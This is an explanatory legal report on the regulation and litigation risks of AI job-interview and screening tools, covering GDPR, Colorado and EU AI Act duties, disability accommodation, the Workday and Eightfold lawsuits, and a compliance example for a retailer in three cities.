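The GDPR gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Exceptions apply, for instance, when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person gives explicit consent, but the employer must then let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring because applicants may feel unable to refuse.

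Having a person approve the final decision may not be enough to avoid this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning probably applies to interview scores if a recruiter in Milan reads only the top-ranked interviews. Ribbon's statement that its technology makes no final decisions would then be a weak defence.

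Employers can reduce their legal risk by having a person review each applicant before rejecting them, as long as that person has the authority to overrule the AI. These reviews use up some of the time the AI saves.

### New duties in 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by then.

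Colorado's law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important employment decisions. Argento, Gordon and Wang of the law firm Littler write that employers must give clear notice, offer a process for human review after an adverse decision and keep records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so rejected applicants can't sue under it. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, adds that an employer has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the tool's role in it. The law also protects people evaluated by a company that does business in Colorado. Read literally, that could include applicants in other states, which the attorney general's rules may need to settle.

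The EU will impose heavier duties. The AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Stan reports that lawmakers delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The supplier will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess the system against the act's requirements before selling it. The employer will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and workers' representatives that it is in use.

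A customer that signs a three-year contract with Dayforce in early 2027 will still be using the product when these duties begin. It should ask Dayforce now to commit to making the AI interviewer comply by then.

### Applicants with disabilities

An employer may have to change the interview for an applicant with a disability. In the United States, this is called a reasonable accommodation, and an employer can refuse it only if it would cause undue hardship. Ontario's Human Rights Code sets a similar limit, and EU law requires reasonable accommodation unless the burden is disproportionate. When Ontario employers select applicants for an assessment, they must also tell them that accommodation is available, even if the applicants haven't asked.

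Accommodations for an AI interview might include accurate captions, written questions, a longer pause before the AI replies or a conversation with a person. Switching off an integrity check may also help, since a screen reader or a stammer can trigger one. The employer needs a contact who can arrange these changes quickly, because an applicant may not discover the problem until the interview has started.

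In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman, identified as D.K. She worked for Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit required a video interview on HireVue's platform, refused her request for captions typed by a human, and turned her down with feedback advising her to practise "active listening".

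Both companies deny wrongdoing. Intuit said it offers reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said Intuit hadn't used an AI assessment in this interview. Whether Intuit used one matters for a claim of biased scoring but much less for the claim about captions, because the duty to accommodate applies to any interview. Neither agency appears to have published a finding. Federal law bars the commission from making such charges public, so the complaint may have moved forward or ended without an announcement.

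### Can applicants sue the supplier?

An employer is still bound by discrimination law when it hands its hiring to another company. It is less clear whether the supplier is liable too. The leading case on that question, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that evaluates applications, not an AI interviewer.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and that every one rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

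The American laws Mobley relied on bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his suit on 19 January 2024 but let him try again. According to the law firm Proskauer, he refiled in February, adding the argument that Workday was an "agent" of its customers. On 12 July, Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, found that argument plausible in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). The laws define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to its software the traditional hiring task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

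Lin supported this with a hypothetical in which a vendor builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers use it unaware of its purpose. If only employers could be liable, no one would be liable for the vendor's intentional discrimination. Seyfarth, another law firm, notes that Lin distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email, to which employers delegate no responsibility. She rejected Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it intended to discriminate, but she let his claim of adverse impact, which lawyers call disparate impact, proceed.

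On 16 May 2025, Lin let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim against Workday as a group, a step that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes as clearing a "low bar". In early 2026, Workday argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from adverse impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but Lin ruled against Workday in March. One of the two courts covers Illinois, so an older applicant in Chicago may have to rely on state law for such a claim. By late April, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026), the two sides had finished arguing over whether an appeals court should review the age ruling immediately. The case has meanwhile continued before Lin.

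On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused the applicants' request to see Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the tests were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could even tell the public that it tests for bias without having to reveal the results. A customer who can't see the results therefore learns little from a supplier's statement that it tests its product.

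On 22 June 2026, Lin issued the latest major ruling on the claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there, even if the applicants and jobs are elsewhere. Under that law, a supplier acting as an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable. She also allowed a claim that the software can screen people out through signs of illness, such as medical leave, but dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Workday called the allegations false and said its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening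 Tools* (2026).

The next dispute is over how many people can sue together. By September, the plaintiffs had asked for class status, as BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says they report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weak evidence about bias, since nearly everyone who joins such a suit has been rejected, but it is better evidence that a rejection alone doesn't prove the AI was involved. Lin will hear both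 motions on 9 March 2027.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In the 2024 and June 2026 rulings, Lin had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and decide only whether the claims could go ahead.

The agent argument could apply to Ribbon, and to Dayforce once it owns Ribbon. Ribbon's software ranks applicants and, when connected to some applicant tracking systems, can move an application to another stage or record its outcome. Those functions resemble the ones that persuaded Lin. An AI interviewer would also leave clearer evidence than a résumé filter. Each completed interview has a transcript and a score, so Ribbon would struggle to argue that nobody knows whom its software assessed. The June ruling is less of a threat because it depends on work done in California, and Ribbon is a Toronto company.

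State laws are making it harder for companies to shift blame to AI or to each other. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Colorado's new law divides liability between developers and employers according to fault, and Argento and colleagues note that it voids some indemnification clauses, in which one company promises to cover the other's legal losses. Such a clause may therefore not protect a Dayforce customer in every state.

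### Is an AI score a consumer report?

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job candidates, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which doesn't require proof of discrimination. The Act regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. An employer that buys such a report must tell the applicant and get permission, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can then dispute any errors.

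Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California court on 20 January 2026. Their complaint, Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, also invokes two California laws. They allege that Eightfold gathers data from social media and other online sources and sells employers "hidden" reports that applicants can't correct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The article names Microsoft and Chevron among Eightfold's customers. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their application. The plaintiffs' central claim, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), is that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a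 consumer report.

The case is now in federal court. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it only supplies software that employers use internally to analyse information from applicants, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). No ruling appears to have been reported.

If the plaintiffs win, Ribbon's interview scores would be a less obvious target for similar lawsuits than Eightfold's scores, because they are based on what applicants tell the employer's own interviewer. Ribbon's wider candidate search looks more open to them, because it uses profiles from outside sources, and the people profiled may not know that an employer is looking.

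### A retailer in Toronto, Chicago and Milan

Suppose that Dayforce has finished its combined product, and a retailer with shops in these three cities switches on the AI interviewer with video under the rules in force in December 2026. It has enough employees for Ontario's disclosure rule to apply. It doesn't hire in New York City, California or Colorado, so their rules are left aside here. Its main duties would be:

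| Duty | Toronto | Chicago | Milan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants | AI use, in the posting; accommodation is available | AI use, how it works and what it assesses | They are speaking to an AI; how the retailer uses their data and reaches decisions |
| Get consent | No specific duty for AI | For AI analysis of video; a written release for any voiceprint or face scan | Use another legal basis where possible |
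| Test | No specific AI audit | No specific AI audit | Assess the risks to applicants' data before launch |
| Keep or delete | Keep the posting for three years | Keep hiring records for one year; delete video within 30 days of a request | Delete data once it is no longer needed |
| Offer an alternative | Accommodation | Accommodation; no AI analysis for those who refuse it | Accommodation; a human decision, or a way to contest the AI's |

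It would be simpler for the retailer to use one careful version of the interview everywhere than to run three. Each job posting would disclose the use of AI. Each invitation would explain in plain words what the software scores and offer a call with a recruiter to anyone who needs or prefers one. The retailer would not reject any applicant without a recruiter's review. It would switch off the gaze and voice checks unless Dayforce could show that they don't collect biometric data.

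The retailer should test the scores for bias even though none of the three cities requires an audit. Discrimination law applies in all of them, and the Illinois amendment forbids AI that has a discriminatory effect. The retailer could compare selection rates by group after the first few hundred interviews in each city, and again whenever Dayforce changes the model or the retailer changes its criteria. It should take extra care in Milan, because EU law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity.

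The retailer needs different record-keeping rules in different places. In Chicago, a request to delete a video could conflict with the federal duty to keep hiring records for a year, so the retailer should get legal advice before it receives its first request. In Milan, the retailer may find it hard to justify keeping a rejected applicant's recording for 24 months, Ribbon's usual maximum, when it filled the shop job in two weeks. It could set a shorter period.

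Dayforce has some legal duties too. In Milan, it must make sure the software identifies itself as an AI, protect applicants' data, and process it only as the retailer instructs. The retailer must also know which other companies handle the data, including OpenAI if Ribbon still uses its models. In Chicago, the biometric law applies to any private company that collects biometric data, so applicants could sue Dayforce as well as the retailer. From December 2027, Dayforce will be responsible for most of the AI Act's technical duties. Those duties could pass to the retailer if it puts its own brand on the interviewer, unless the contract assigns them to Dayforce.

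The retailer can't meet its own obligations without information from Dayforce. Its contract should require Dayforce to share bias test results, describe what each score and integrity check measures, and give notice before changing the model. If Dayforce refuses to share the test results, the retailer must test the scores itself or accept a risk it can't measure.
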